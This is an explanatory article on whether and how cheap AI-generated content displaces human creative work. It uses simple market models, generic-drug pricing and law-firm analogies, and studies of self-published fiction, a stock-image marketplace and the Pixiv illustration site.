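# When cheap generated content fails to displace human work, and why

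## What counts as displacement

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music and other work on request, at almost no cost per item. Generated content is work that this software makes with little or no human labour per piece. Human-made work is work for which a person did the main creative or skilled labour. Cheap generated content has affected human-made work differently in different fields. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about two decades, yet newspapers outside the chess world followed a title match between two young grandmasters in Geneva in November 2026, according to the press review in ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026). In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who responded said they had lost work to software, according to European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK*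 (2024).

The two facts measure different things. One concerns an audience, which can be large even when very few players are paid. The other is the number of people who lost some work, which doesn't show how much they lost. Arguments about whether machines "replace" people often go wrong by confusing measures like these, before anyone has looked at any evidence.

### Five measures

Displacement is a fall in human work caused by a cheaper machine substitute. The fall can be in the quantity of human-made work that people buy, its price, the number of jobs, the income per worker, or the share of the public's attention that human work receives. Some of these can rise while others fall.

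In an invented market for greeting-card designs, 100 designers sell 10,000 designs a year at $30 each. Then generated designs go on sale for almost nothing. Total sales double to 20,000 designs a year, human output falls by a fifth, and the price of a human-made design falls by a third.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made designs sold | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Price of a human-made design | $30 | $20 | −33% |
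| Revenue from human-made designs | $300,000 | $160,000 | −47% |
| Human share of all designs sold | 100% | 40% | −60 points |
| Income per designer, if all 100 stay | $3,000 | $1,600 | −47% |
| Income per designer, if 50 leave | $3,000 | $3,200 | +7% |

Human revenue is now about 53% of its old level (0.8 × 0.67), although most human work survived, in the sense that four designs in five still sell. As the last two rows show, if half the designers give up, those who remain earn slightly more than before, so a survey of working designers would not detect the drop in total revenue.

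### Substitutes and new buyers

The generator's advantage is its low marginal cost, the cost of making one more item. Each item takes a designer some hours of work, while a generator can make another for almost nothing. Competition among sellers tends to push the price down towards the generator's marginal cost, and a designer cannot charge that little for long.

How much this hurts depends on which products buyers regard as substitutes, meaning they will take one in place of the other, so a lower price for one reduces demand for the other. Some buyers of generated designs would otherwise have paid a person. Others would have bought nothing at the old price, so their purchases are market expansion. In the card example, human sales fell by 2,000 while generated sales rose to 12,000. If each buyer takes one design, only one in six generated sales replaced a human one, and counting all 12,000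 as lost human sales overstates the number of lost sales sixfold.

The price effect works in the opposite direction. Designers lost $140,000, of which $60,000 came from buyers who switched (2,000 designs at $30). The other $80,000, most of the loss, came from the 8,000 designs that people still bought from humans, each now $10 cheaper.

Self-published fiction is a real market in which revenue has not kept pace with the number of titles. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction books, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily Amazon sales records. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Some of that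 fall is probably an artefact, because the sample starts with no older books, while later quarters include titles long past their launch, when most books sell less.

Another of their comparisons avoids this problem and deserves more weight. It covers each book's revenue from pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale, and includes only books that sold at least one copy. Books released in 2025 earned less than books released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books in which the software found no AI text, earnings fell in seven of the eight, so poor generated novels pulling down the average cannot fully explain the decline.

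Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that the number of titles grows faster than the money and the top ranks available to them. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles but only 11.3% of launch revenue. They still had an effect because there were so many of them. Each week the researchers ranked the sampled books within each genre, and by the second quarter of 2026 books with at least some AI text held roughly 40% of the top 25 places, up from almost none in early 2023. Those places are a fair proxy for attention, since readers browse from the top. However, the data are observational and cannot show how many readers of a generated romance would otherwise have bought one written by a person.

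Those readers had little information to judge the books by. None of the books carried a disclosure about AI, the previews on sale pages are short, and Amazon's self-publishing service lists titles without any gatekeeping. A buyer who cares about quality or origin can inspect each book, which takes time, or rely on a trusted intermediary, such as an agency, platform, publisher or certifier. The intermediary selects work, stakes its reputation on the selection, and takes a share of the price. Its selection should become more valuable as the amount of unsorted work grows. The publisher Hachette acted in this role in 2026 when it cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found the text to be largely AI-generated. The case also shows the limits of such vouching, because the evidence came from outside Hachette, after it had taken the book on.

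### From sales to jobs

Sales of human work also differ from jobs for humans. The usual vocabulary comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. This displacement effect lowers labour's share of income. Cheaper production may also raise output, and with it the demand for people in tasks they still perform. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise both labour's share and the demand for labour, which is called the reinstatement effect. Whether employment grows depends on the balance of these effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, as well as weaker reinstatement and slower productivity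 growth.

Their displacement effect is narrower than the everyday word. It concerns tasks, and total employment can rise while it is at work.

Reinstatement is substantial over long periods. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers held kinds of jobs that had not existed before 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* But this new work requires new and scarce expertise, so there is no reason to expect the people who lost the old jobs to get the new ones. Jeffrey C. Dixon described a poll of 1,250 employed adults in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, about 3% had lost a job for AI-related reasons, 6% had landed roles that AI created, and 9% had received promotions linked to AI. The 3% is probably too low, because a sample of employed adults excludes everyone who lost a job and has not found another.

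Automating part of a job can also help the person who still does the rest. The best-known argument for this is in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), by the MIT economist David Autor. It borrows the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, in which one bad step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has ten steps. If nine of them each succeed 90% of the time, all nine succeed only about 39% of the time, and extra care over the tenth is mostly wasted. If machines raise the nine to 99% each, all nine succeed about 91% of the time. The same improvement in the tenth step, which a person still does, is then worth about 2.4 times as much.

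Autor's example was the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. From 1988 to 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but banks opened over 40% more urban branches, partly because of deregulation, and tellers moved from counting cash to selling loans and credit cards.

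Autor did not offer this as a general law, and set out three conditions on which the outcome depends:

- whether workers supply the tasks that the machine complements or the ones it takes over (a labourer who is good with a shovel and cannot drive an excavator loses);
- how easily newcomers can enter the remaining work and hold down its pay;
- how much more people buy when the product gets cheaper or they themselves get richer.

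The first condition looks harder for creative workers to meet now than in 2015, when Autor listed creativity among the human strengths that computers would amplify. Generated content now competes directly with creative work. The O-ring argument applies to the tenth step only as long as a machine cannot do that step too.

When part of a job survives automation, pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over mostly the simpler tasks of bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The remaining work needed more expertise and fewer people could do it, so employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million while real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Among stock and inventory clerks, software took over the expert tasks. More people could then do the job,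 so employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Automation therefore displaced the bookkeepers if displacement is measured by jobs, but the inventory clerks if it is measured by income per worker. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeeping employment may instead have fallen because higher productivity exhausted demand for the work, but pay and employment diverged under either explanation.

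A creator's income can rise while their own sales fall. In the theoretical model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), creators receive a share of the revenue from generated content in return for the work used to train the generator. They lose customers to generated content but can still end up better off because they are paid for their data. The payments also push more buyers towards generated content, and consumers are worse off. No one has yet shown that a real market behaves this way, but the model gives a reason to treat lost sales and lost income separately.

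### When a prediction can be scored

The prediction "AI will replace illustrators" is too vague to test. It would have to specify which work AI will replace, how replacement will be measured, by what date, and against what baseline.

An occupation's name is often too broad to identify the work in question. Employers may hire fewer people into exposed jobs, or they may keep the job title and change what the person does. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates these two adjustments, and a count of job titles captures only the change in hiring. The choice of measure also affects how forecasts are judged, since a forecast that automation would "hurt" bookkeepers is right or wrong depending on whether it meant their jobs or their wages.

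Whether work counts as displaced can depend on the period measured. A forecast in 1980 that machines would reduce the number of bank tellers would have looked wrong thirty years later. But teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Autor's figures were correct for the period they covered, but people who still cite tellers as proof that automation spares jobs are relying on data that ends too early.

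The comparison is the hardest part, because sales and jobs change for many reasons. In a before-and-after figure, losses caused by a recession can look like displacement. The common remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. The data on novels allow a rough version. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book rose 35% between the 2023 and 2025 releases in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre that AI text reached latest and least, and fell in the other seven genres. That fits displacement, but growing popularity of fantasy would produce the same pattern.

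Researchers can also run the same calculation on years before the technology existed. One estimate in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) covers employment growth in 686 US occupations from May 2022 to May 2025. The estimated response is −0.007, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.008. For 2016 to 2019, it is 0.010, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.034. Neither differs clearly from zero. Such a null result limits how large the average job loss could be, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. The employment data come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, a serious gap for studying freelance illustrators or translators.

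For the card designers, a forecast that could be scored might be that British greeting-card publishers will pay human designers at least 30% less in total in 2028 than in 2025, after inflation. The forecast would also require this fall to exceed any fall in the publishers' payments to printers by at least 20 percentage points, because people may send fewer cards, which would reduce payments to both groups.

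A forecast of near-total displacement could fail for several reasons. The market may split into cheap and expensive tiers, or buyers may pay extra for work because a person made it. They may want a trusted intermediary to choose for them, or a person who is accountable for errors. Some may want to see a performer live or watch people compete.

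## How a cheap substitute divides a market

A cheap product and an expensive one can share a market when some buyers care more about quality than others. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, give a simple model of this. All buyers agree on which item is better, and each buys at most one. A buyer values an item at its quality multiplied by how strongly they care about quality, so the same improvement can be worth little to one buyer and a lot to another.

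### A market with two tiers

Take an invented market for illustrations. Let s be the quality of an illustration, with human-made work at s = 1, and let p be its price in dollars. Each buyer has a taste for quality, t, and tastes range evenly from 0 to 1, so the buyers between 0.6 and 0.7 make up a tenth of the total. A buyer who pays p for an illustration of quality s gains, in dollars,

100·s·t − p

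Buyers choose whichever illustration gives them the larger gain, and buy nothing if every gain would be negative.

At first people make all the illustrations and charge $40 each. A buyer with taste t gains 100t − 40 from an illustration, which is positive when t is above 0.4, so 60% of buyers purchase one.

Then generated illustrations become available for $5. They are half as good (s = 0.5), so a buyer with taste t gains 50t − 5 from one. An art director with a taste of 0.9 gains $50 from human work and $40 from generated work, so they stay with the illustrator. A blogger with a taste of 0.5 gains $10 from human work and $20 from generated work, so they switch. A student with a taste of 0.2 never bought illustrations, because a $40 one was worth only $20 to them, but they gain $5 from a generated one.

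The two gains are equal at t = 0.7. The 30% of buyers above that point still choose human work, half as many as before. The 60% between 0.1 and 0.7 choose generated work, and the market grows from 60% of buyers to 90%. Half of the generated sales replace human ones, and the other half go to buyers who previously bought nothing. Illustrators' revenue falls from $2,400 to $1,200 for every 100 buyers.

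American civil courts offer a rough example, since representing yourself is cheap and hiring a lawyer is expensive. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found that 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved a self-represented party in fiscal 2025. The figure had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Compared with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, the rise was 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Yet household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. That fits a market in which many of the new litigants would otherwise have dropped the matter, though the spending data cannot show what any of them would have done.

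### Machines that keep improving

A buyer chooses human work only if the difference in quality is worth more to them than the difference in price. In the example, the price difference is $35 and the quality difference is worth 100·(1 − s)·t, where s is now the machine's quality. The share of buyers who choose human work is therefore 1 − 0.35/(1 − s), and each improvement in the machine reduces illustrators' sales by more than the last. The right-hand column of the table adds the value buyers place on human origin, explained below.

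| Machine quality | Share choosing human work | Share if human origin is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% |

If buyers place no value on origin, human sales reach zero once machine quality passes 0.65. Machine work is still clearly worse at that point, but even the keenest buyer no longer finds the difference worth $35.

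Illustrators can respond by cutting their price. If the machine's quality is 0.5, a price of $27.50 would bring in the most revenue, about $1,510 from every 100 buyers. The cut helps only illustrators whose time costs less than $27.50 per picture.

Sellers of the cheap product can also lose when the quality gap closes. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, analysed sellers who choose their quality first and then set prices. Two sellers choose different qualities because the more alike their products are, the harder they have to compete on price. With identical products and no production costs, both would earn nothing, so the seller of the worse product has a reason not to catch up.

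The reason to hold quality down disappears when a third seller enters, at least in the case Shaked and Sutton solved, where the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. The seller with the lowest of the three qualities then sells nothing, so competition pushes quality to the highest possible level and prices to zero. Generative AI has many competing suppliers, so illustrators would be unwise to count on any of them to hold quality down to protect its margins.

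So far buyers have cared only about the picture. Suppose each of them also gets $20 of value from knowing that a person made it. The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay for an otherwise equal work because they believe a person made it. The gain from human work becomes 100t + 20 − 40. At a machine quality of 0.8, where illustrators would otherwise sell nothing, the quarter of buyers with tastes above 0.75 now choose human work.

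A quality gap protects human work only while the gap lasts. The value buyers place on human origin need not shrink as machines improve, since better output does not change who made it, but it may be too small to sustain human sales. At a human price of $40, those sales still reach zero once machine quality passes 0.85. When the machine's work is as good as the illustrator's, the value of origin has to cover the whole price difference, so if buyers value origin at $20, the human price can be at most $25.

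Differences in how much extra buyers would pay for human work can matter more than the average. If human work cost $40 and machine work of equal quality cost $5, the price difference would be $35. If the extra amount buyers would pay ranged evenly from zero to $50, about 30% of them would choose human work, even though the average is only $25. If every buyer would pay exactly $25 extra, none would choose human work.

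*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a model of creators who choose whether to use AI, also allows generated content to be better than human work, not just worse. When it is better, buyers will choose human work only if they value its human origin enough to make up for its lower quality and higher price. The $20 premium for human origin is only an assumption, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no such premium among people who paid real money to play computer games.

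### Why the dearer product may get dearer

In the illustration market, cheap competition gives human sellers a reason to lower their price. Makers of branded drugs have often raised theirs.

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the branded original and sells for a fraction of the price. A 1984 law made it easier for generics to enter the American market after a patent expired, according to Henry Grabowski and John Vernon's *Brand Loyalty, Entry, and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (1992). Generics' share of US retail prescriptions grew from 18.6% in 1984 to 74.5% in 2009, according to *Brand Loyalty, Generic Entry and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (2010). In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997), Frank and Salkever studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. After generics entered the market, generic prices fell sharply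 while branded prices rose.

Grabowski and Vernon, like Frank and Salkever, explained why a brand can raise its price after a generic arrives by dividing buyers into a loyal group and a price-sensitive one. Suppose that 40 of a brand's 100 buyers are loyal and would pay up to $60, while the other 60 would pay up to $40. The brand earns more by charging $40 and selling to everyone ($4,000) than by charging $60 and selling only to loyal buyers ($2,400). A generic at $5 then takes the 60 price-sensitive buyers. To win them back, the brand would have to cut its price to about $5 and would collect only about $500, so it does better to charge the loyal buyers $60, even though its revenue is 40% lower than before the generic arrived.

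In practice, brand-name drugs lose sales quickly once generics arrive. Aitken, Berndt and colleagues (2013), in *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses*, followed six widely used drugs whose American exclusivity ended between 2009 and 2013. The brands kept raising their prices, and generics accounted for 60% of prescriptions within three months for all six drugs, and 90% within 13 months. Across the industry, expiring patents cost brands nearly $29 billion of revenue in 2012.

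When generics arrive, brand-name drugs lose sales more consistently than they rise in price. *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited* (Saha and Xu, 2021) tracked 78 drugs that first faced generic competition between 2009 and 2020. Relative to drug prices in general, brand prices rose 6.0% per year before generics arrived and fell 1.3% per year afterwards. These are list prices, before discounts and rebates, so they don't show what buyers paid. *Dynamics of price competition in Italian pharmaceutical off-patent market* (2022) found that brand prices in Italy also fell, along with generic prices.

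Saha and Xu think the American market changed because of changes on the buying side. Insurers now charge patients least for generics, and most states require pharmacists to dispense them unless the doctor forbids it. Three companies that manage drug benefits for insurers and employers accounted for 90% of purchasing in 2017. A patient's loyalty to a brand is worth less to its maker when somebody else does the buying. A client's loyalty to an illustrator could also be worth less if the client buys through a procurement department.

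Evidence from drugs also suggests that a cheap entrant doesn't always enlarge the market. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Generic Entry*, Castanheira, Ornaghi and Siotis (2019) studied hundreds of American drugs between 1994 and 2003 and found that the combined market share of a drug's brand and generic versions typically fell after generics entered. The usual explanation is partly that brands stop advertising a drug when others can sell it. The pattern may have weakened since then, as total use rose for four of the six drugs that Aitken and colleagues followed.

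Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, apply Frank and Salkever's reasoning to AI and law firms. In their model, if an expensive firm doesn't use AI itself, its best markup is one divided by the average price sensitivity of its remaining work. Suppose a $1 price rise drives away 2% of the work clients are reluctant to move and 5% of the work they move easily. If the firm has equal amounts of each, the average sensitivity is 0.035 and the best markup is about $29. If easily moved work shrinks to a fifth of the total, the average drops to 0.026 and the best markup rises to about $38.

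The largest American law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 while their hours stayed nearly flat, and demand grew faster at cheaper firms. These figures are weaker evidence of generative AI's effect than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the shift in work began before it. Average prices can also rise when no one charges more. An illustrator who does ten jobs at $20 and ten at $60 charges $40 on average. If the $20 jobs disappear, the average rises to $60, but income falls from $800 to $600.

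Another difference is that only one company sells a given drug brand, whereas thousands of illustrators compete with each other. An illustrator can raise prices as the brands do only with clients who want that particular illustrator's work. Clients who just want a human illustrator will go to a colleague who hasn't raised prices.

### Versions, commissions and service

A seller can also create the tiers itself, a practice economists call versioning. A photographer might offer a small file for personal use and a full-size file with commercial rights. The photographer can't tell which buyers are professionals, so she has to set prices that lead each group to choose the version meant for it. Mussa and Rosen showed that this gives a seller with no competitors a reason to make the cheap version worse.

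In the notation used above, an amateur with a taste of 0.4 will pay $20 for a version of quality 0.5. A professional with a taste of 0.9 would gain $25 by buying it at that price. The full version is worth $90 to the professional, but if the photographer charges more than $65 for it, the professional will buy the cheap version instead. If the photographer cuts the cheap version's quality to 0.3, its price has to fall to $12, but the full version can now sell for $75. The photographer loses $8 on each amateur and gains $10 on each professional, so the change pays if there are more than four professionals for every five amateurs.

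A generator takes this control away because the photographer cannot make the rival's product worse. If anyone can get a picture of quality 0.5 for $5, the professional gains $40 from it and will pay at most $50 for the photographer's.

Drug companies have responded by selling the cheap tier too, through "authorized generics" sold under licence from the brand. In four of the cases Aitken and colleagues studied, the brand did this during the first 180 days, when only one independent generic was allowed to compete. Brand and licensee together kept about half of prescriptions for two of the drugs and about two-thirds for the other two. A picture agency could likewise sell generated images beside human ones, which would protect its revenue but do little for the illustrators.

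Buyers of a commissioned portrait or a company logo each want something different, whereas buyers in the quality-tier model all agree on which product is best. How far this protects human work depends on how well a machine can tailor its output, and theorists have made opposite assumptions about that. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) assumes that generated content is easy to make but impersonal, with little control over the result. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* assumes that buyers can use prompts to get content that matches their taste exactly, while human creators offer only their own style. In a variant of that model where prompting takes a lot of effort, demand for human work can recover.

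The impersonal version looks dated for images and text, where a user can ask for one change after another at almost no cost. Commissions are probably safer where clients cannot say what they want until they see it, or where the designer has learned from earlier jobs what the client will reject. The law-firm model of Zhang and colleagues includes such a "match advantage" alongside what is at stake. A client pays for the better firm when

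stake × (difference in chance of success) + match advantage ≥ difference in price

If the better firm succeeds 95% of the time and the cheaper one 90%, the difference justifies $50,000 in extra fees on a $1 million matter, but only $500 on a $10,000 one. High stakes therefore have the same effect as a strong taste for quality. Both protect the better firm less as the cheaper one catches up, but the advantage of a better match can remain.

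Bundling means selling several things for one price. Suppose illustrators add a service, such as revisions and help with printing, that is worth $15 to every buyer and costs $5 to provide. If they raise their price from $40 to $45 to cover it, their share of buyers rises from 30% to 50% against a machine of quality 0.5. But someone else can offer the same service with generated pictures. If a print shop sells the two together for $10, the illustrators' share falls back to 30%. People who provide the service still have work, but the service no longer increases illustrators' sales.

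### Where tiers fail

A market can have tiers only if prices can differ. Suppose a second illustrator, of quality 0.8, works beside the original one, and generated pictures have quality 0.5 and cost $5. At $25, the second illustrator would sell to about 8% of buyers, those with tastes between 0.67 and 0.75. Stock-image platforms, however, tend to set one price for everyone. If a marketplace does this and charges $40 for all human work, the second illustrator sells nothing, and the better illustrator cannot charge more for higher quality.

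A platform that sells both human and generated work may have its own reasons to set a high price for the human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a platform where two creators of different quality sell at the same price. When the platform doesn't pay for training data, it keeps that price low enough for the weaker creator to keep selling, because a creator who earned nothing would leave and withdraw their data. When it has to pay for the data, those payments keep the weaker creator on the platform, so it raises the price of human work. The weaker creator then loses every sale, even though generated content is no better or cheaper than before.

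Buyers must also be able to judge quality before they pay. Suppose that a third of the unlabelled pictures on a site are human-made, with quality 1, and the rest are generated, with quality 0.5. Average quality is about 0.67, so even the keenest buyer, who would value a known human picture at $100, values an unlabelled one at about $67. Because that buyer could gain $45 by buying a known generated picture for $5, they will pay at most about $22 for the unlabelled one. Illustrators who need $40 leave the site, the human share falls, and buyers offer still less. This process, called adverse selection, can remove the expensive tier even when plenty of buyers would have paid for it.

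Some uses don't benefit from quality beyond a certain point. A picture on an internal slide, for example, only has to be recognisable. Suppose that half of the buyers in the illustration market have such uses and gain nothing from quality above 0.5. Before generated pictures are available, only a fifth of these buyers will pay $40, so human work sells to 40% of the whole market. Once generated pictures of quality 0.5 go on sale for $5, these buyers all stop buying human work, and illustrators cannot win them back by drawing better. The human share of the whole market drops to 15%.

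## Stock images and illustration

Stock images often serve buyers who need only an adequate picture, such as a blogger writing about petrol prices who wants a picture of someone filling up a car. Photographers and illustrators upload their work to a stock agency with titles and keywords, and the agency checks it. Customers search the agency's library and pay for a licence to use a picture without owning it. The agency can license the same picture to many customers.

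Sellers earn little from each licence. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large platform that pays them 33% of the price. If a customer pays $30 a month for ten pictures, each picture costs $3 and its seller gets about $1. Most pictures in the study (73%) had never sold. The platform charges the same price for every picture, and Getty Images, its cheaper brand iStock, and Adobe Stock also charge uniform prices for most images.

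Stock agencies divide their pictures into creative and editorial. Creative images are generic or staged, such as two models shaking hands in an office, and companies use them in advertisements, websites and brochures. Editorial images show real events, people and brands, and mostly illustrate news. A generated image can replace the staged handshake but not a news photograph of a goal, because it cannot show readers how the player scored, however realistic it looks.

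### Opening a marketplace to generated images

In December 2022 the platform in Goldberg and Lam's study announced that sellers could offer generated images if they labelled them. The policy took effect six months later. The platform kept generated images out of editorial content, including pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore use difference-in-differences, with the markets that stayed closed to generated images as the unaffected group.

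Each narrow search term counted as a market. "Tennis ball" was open, for example, and "Starbucks" was closed. The sample contained 1,841 terms, including 395 brands, and 3.3 million images from 62,000 sellers. The AI labels are probably fairly reliable, because sellers who hid their use of AI risked losing their accounts and the platform had its own detection tools.

The table gives the estimated effects once the policy was in force. The right-hand column comes from a later version of the study, which *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) summarised for a talk. "Human-made" means the seller used no generative AI for any part of the image.

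| Measure (per month) | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Human-made images sold | −32% | −28% |

In their summary, Goldberg and Lam report increases of 78% in new images and 39% in sales, but these figures are changes in natural logarithms. A rise of 0.39 in the logarithm of sales is an increase of about 48%.

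In both versions, generated images displaced some human-made ones while the market grew. For every 100 images sold before, the 2025 estimates imply about 148 sold afterwards, 68 of them human-made and 80 generated. If every lost sale of a human-made image went to a generated one, two in five generated sales replaced a human-made image. The 2026 estimates imply one in four. When Goldberg and Lam ran the calculation on the number of images sold instead of logarithms, the share was about half.

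Since every image has the same price and royalty rate, royalties from human-made images probably fell about as much as their sales. Sales fell 32%, but the number of sellers also fell 22%, so those who stayed sold about 12% less each. Under the 2026 estimates, they sold about as much as before, so the whole loss fell on the people who left.

Sales of human-made images also became more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares, so ten equal sellers score 1,000 and five score 2,000. The score for human-made images rose by about 540 from an average of 1,400, roughly equivalent to going from seven equal sellers to five.

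Goldberg and Lam concluded that mostly the weaker photographers left. They measured quality using a model trained on older images to predict which would sell. The average score of new human-made images rose after the policy, but only by 0.12 from about 49.3. The rise in concentration suggests that some of those who left had sold a fair amount.

In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam reported that generated images made the selection more varied. Goldberg's 2026 summary instead describes the images as clustered in a narrow range of visual characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, and reports that people who worked without AI moved into niches.

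Part of the decline happened before the platform accepted any generated images. In the six months after the announcement, sales of human-made images were already 13% lower than in the closed markets, and the number of sellers was 16% lower. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to sellers leaving early, which gave buyers less reason to visit. However, some buyers may have started making their own pictures with tools such as Midjourney, which would reduce sales of tennis ball pictures more than sales of Starbucks shopfront pictures. Goldberg and Lam doubt that this mattered much, because customers come to the platform mainly for reliable sourcing and copyright. If it did matter, some of the measured displacement came from pictures buyers made themselves rather than from generated images sold on the platform, and the increase in total sales would understate how many more pictures people used.

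The closed markets, which cover brand pictures, are an imperfect comparison too. Before the policy, 82% of new images in them sold, against 24% elsewhere. Some buyers may also have switched from a photograph of a branded coffee cup to a generated plain one, which would reduce sales in the closed markets and make the loss in the open ones look smaller than it was. Any photographers who moved into brand pictures to escape the competition would bias the estimates for new images and active sellers the other way. When Goldberg and Lam matched each open market mainly with the closed markets whose pictures looked least like its own, they again found more new images overall and fewer human-made ones.

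### Pictures of people and niche subjects

On this platform, a picture of a person needs a model release, which is that person's signed permission to use their likeness. Releases make photographs of people more expensive to produce, but they can also be an obstacle for generated images, since an invented face may resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam suggest that releases give photographers a legal way to set their work apart.

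The number of new human-made images fell less in markets where most pictures showed people (about 17%) than in other markets (23%). But sales of human-made images fell by about 32% in the people markets and 31% elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The people markets also attracted more generated images, with total uploads up 145%, compared with 87% elsewhere. Model releases, the signed consent forms from people pictured, may therefore have encouraged photographers to stay, but there is no sign that they protected sales.

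Sellers and buyers behaved differently in niche subjects, too. Goldberg and Lam warn that small markets are particularly at risk and describe production there as tipping almost completely to generated work. They split the markets at 374 images, the median size before the policy. Total uploads rose by about 163% in the smaller markets and 85% in the larger ones, so human-made images became a smaller share of the selection in niches, although the amount of human work held up better there.

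| Change in human-made images | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| New images | −13% | −25% |
| Images sold | −23% | −38% |

Whether niche markets are at greater risk therefore depends on the measure. A photographer of rare beetles would face more generated images of beetles than before, but would probably have lost fewer sales than a photographer of office meetings. But the chance that a new human-made image would sell fell further in the smaller markets, by 7 percentage points compared with 4 in larger ones. Photographers in the smaller markets cut their output by less than buyers cut their purchases, so more of them may leave later.

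### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Unlike stock photographers, many illustrators make money by posting pictures that are free to view, building an audience, and selling subscriptions, commissions or books to some of their viewers. Pixiv, a Japanese site with more than 100 million users, is the largest platform for this kind of work in anime and manga styles.

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched an image generator called NovelAI, which was unusually good at anime and manga styles and cost as little as $10 a month. In November, 22% of new illustrations on the art-sharing site Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. NovelAI gave different details each time, even for the same instructions. This hardly matters in a single picture, but a comic's characters need the same hair and clothes in every panel.

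Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of NovelAI's launch, comparing illustrators with comic artists among about 735,000 people who had posted before it. After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators whose posts mostly linked to commercial sites, and 9.4% among the rest. The most prolific 1% cut back most, by roughly 15%, while the least prolific half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that some less experienced illustrators used AI to help with sketches or details.

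Viewers' attention fell more than output. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics. An illustrator who relies on turning viewers into subscribers would have less reason to post.

Kim and colleagues then looked at franchises, since most art on Pixiv depicts characters from games, comics or television. Human-made illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises with more generated illustrations. For a franchise where generated illustrations arrived at half the rate at which people had posted illustrations before the launch, the fitted trend implies about 45% fewer bookmarks per human-made illustration than in a franchise with none. The extra fall in uploads was much smaller, about 7%, and the evidence for it is weaker.

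These differences make it less likely that illustrators stopped posting only out of anger or fear. The most exposed illustrators also changed what they drew, using fewer of the tags common on generated pictures and covering more franchises. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon, for example, might add Naruto.

The number of generated pictures seems to have mattered more than the appeal of each one. During its first three months on the site, a generated illustration received 63 bookmarks a month on average, compared with 75 for a human-made one. But newcomers who used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted fewer than two. Fewer than one in 200 established artists switched to AI, and newcomers made about 90% of the generated pictures.

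An earlier study of the site, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), found that generated work could not yet replace the top human creators. Views and bookmarks for human work were concentrated on the most popular artists, while those for generated work were spread more evenly. Human artists also left about five times as many comments on each other's work as on generated work. The finding about top creators is compatible with the fall among the most prolific illustrators, because those who post most are not necessarily the most popular.

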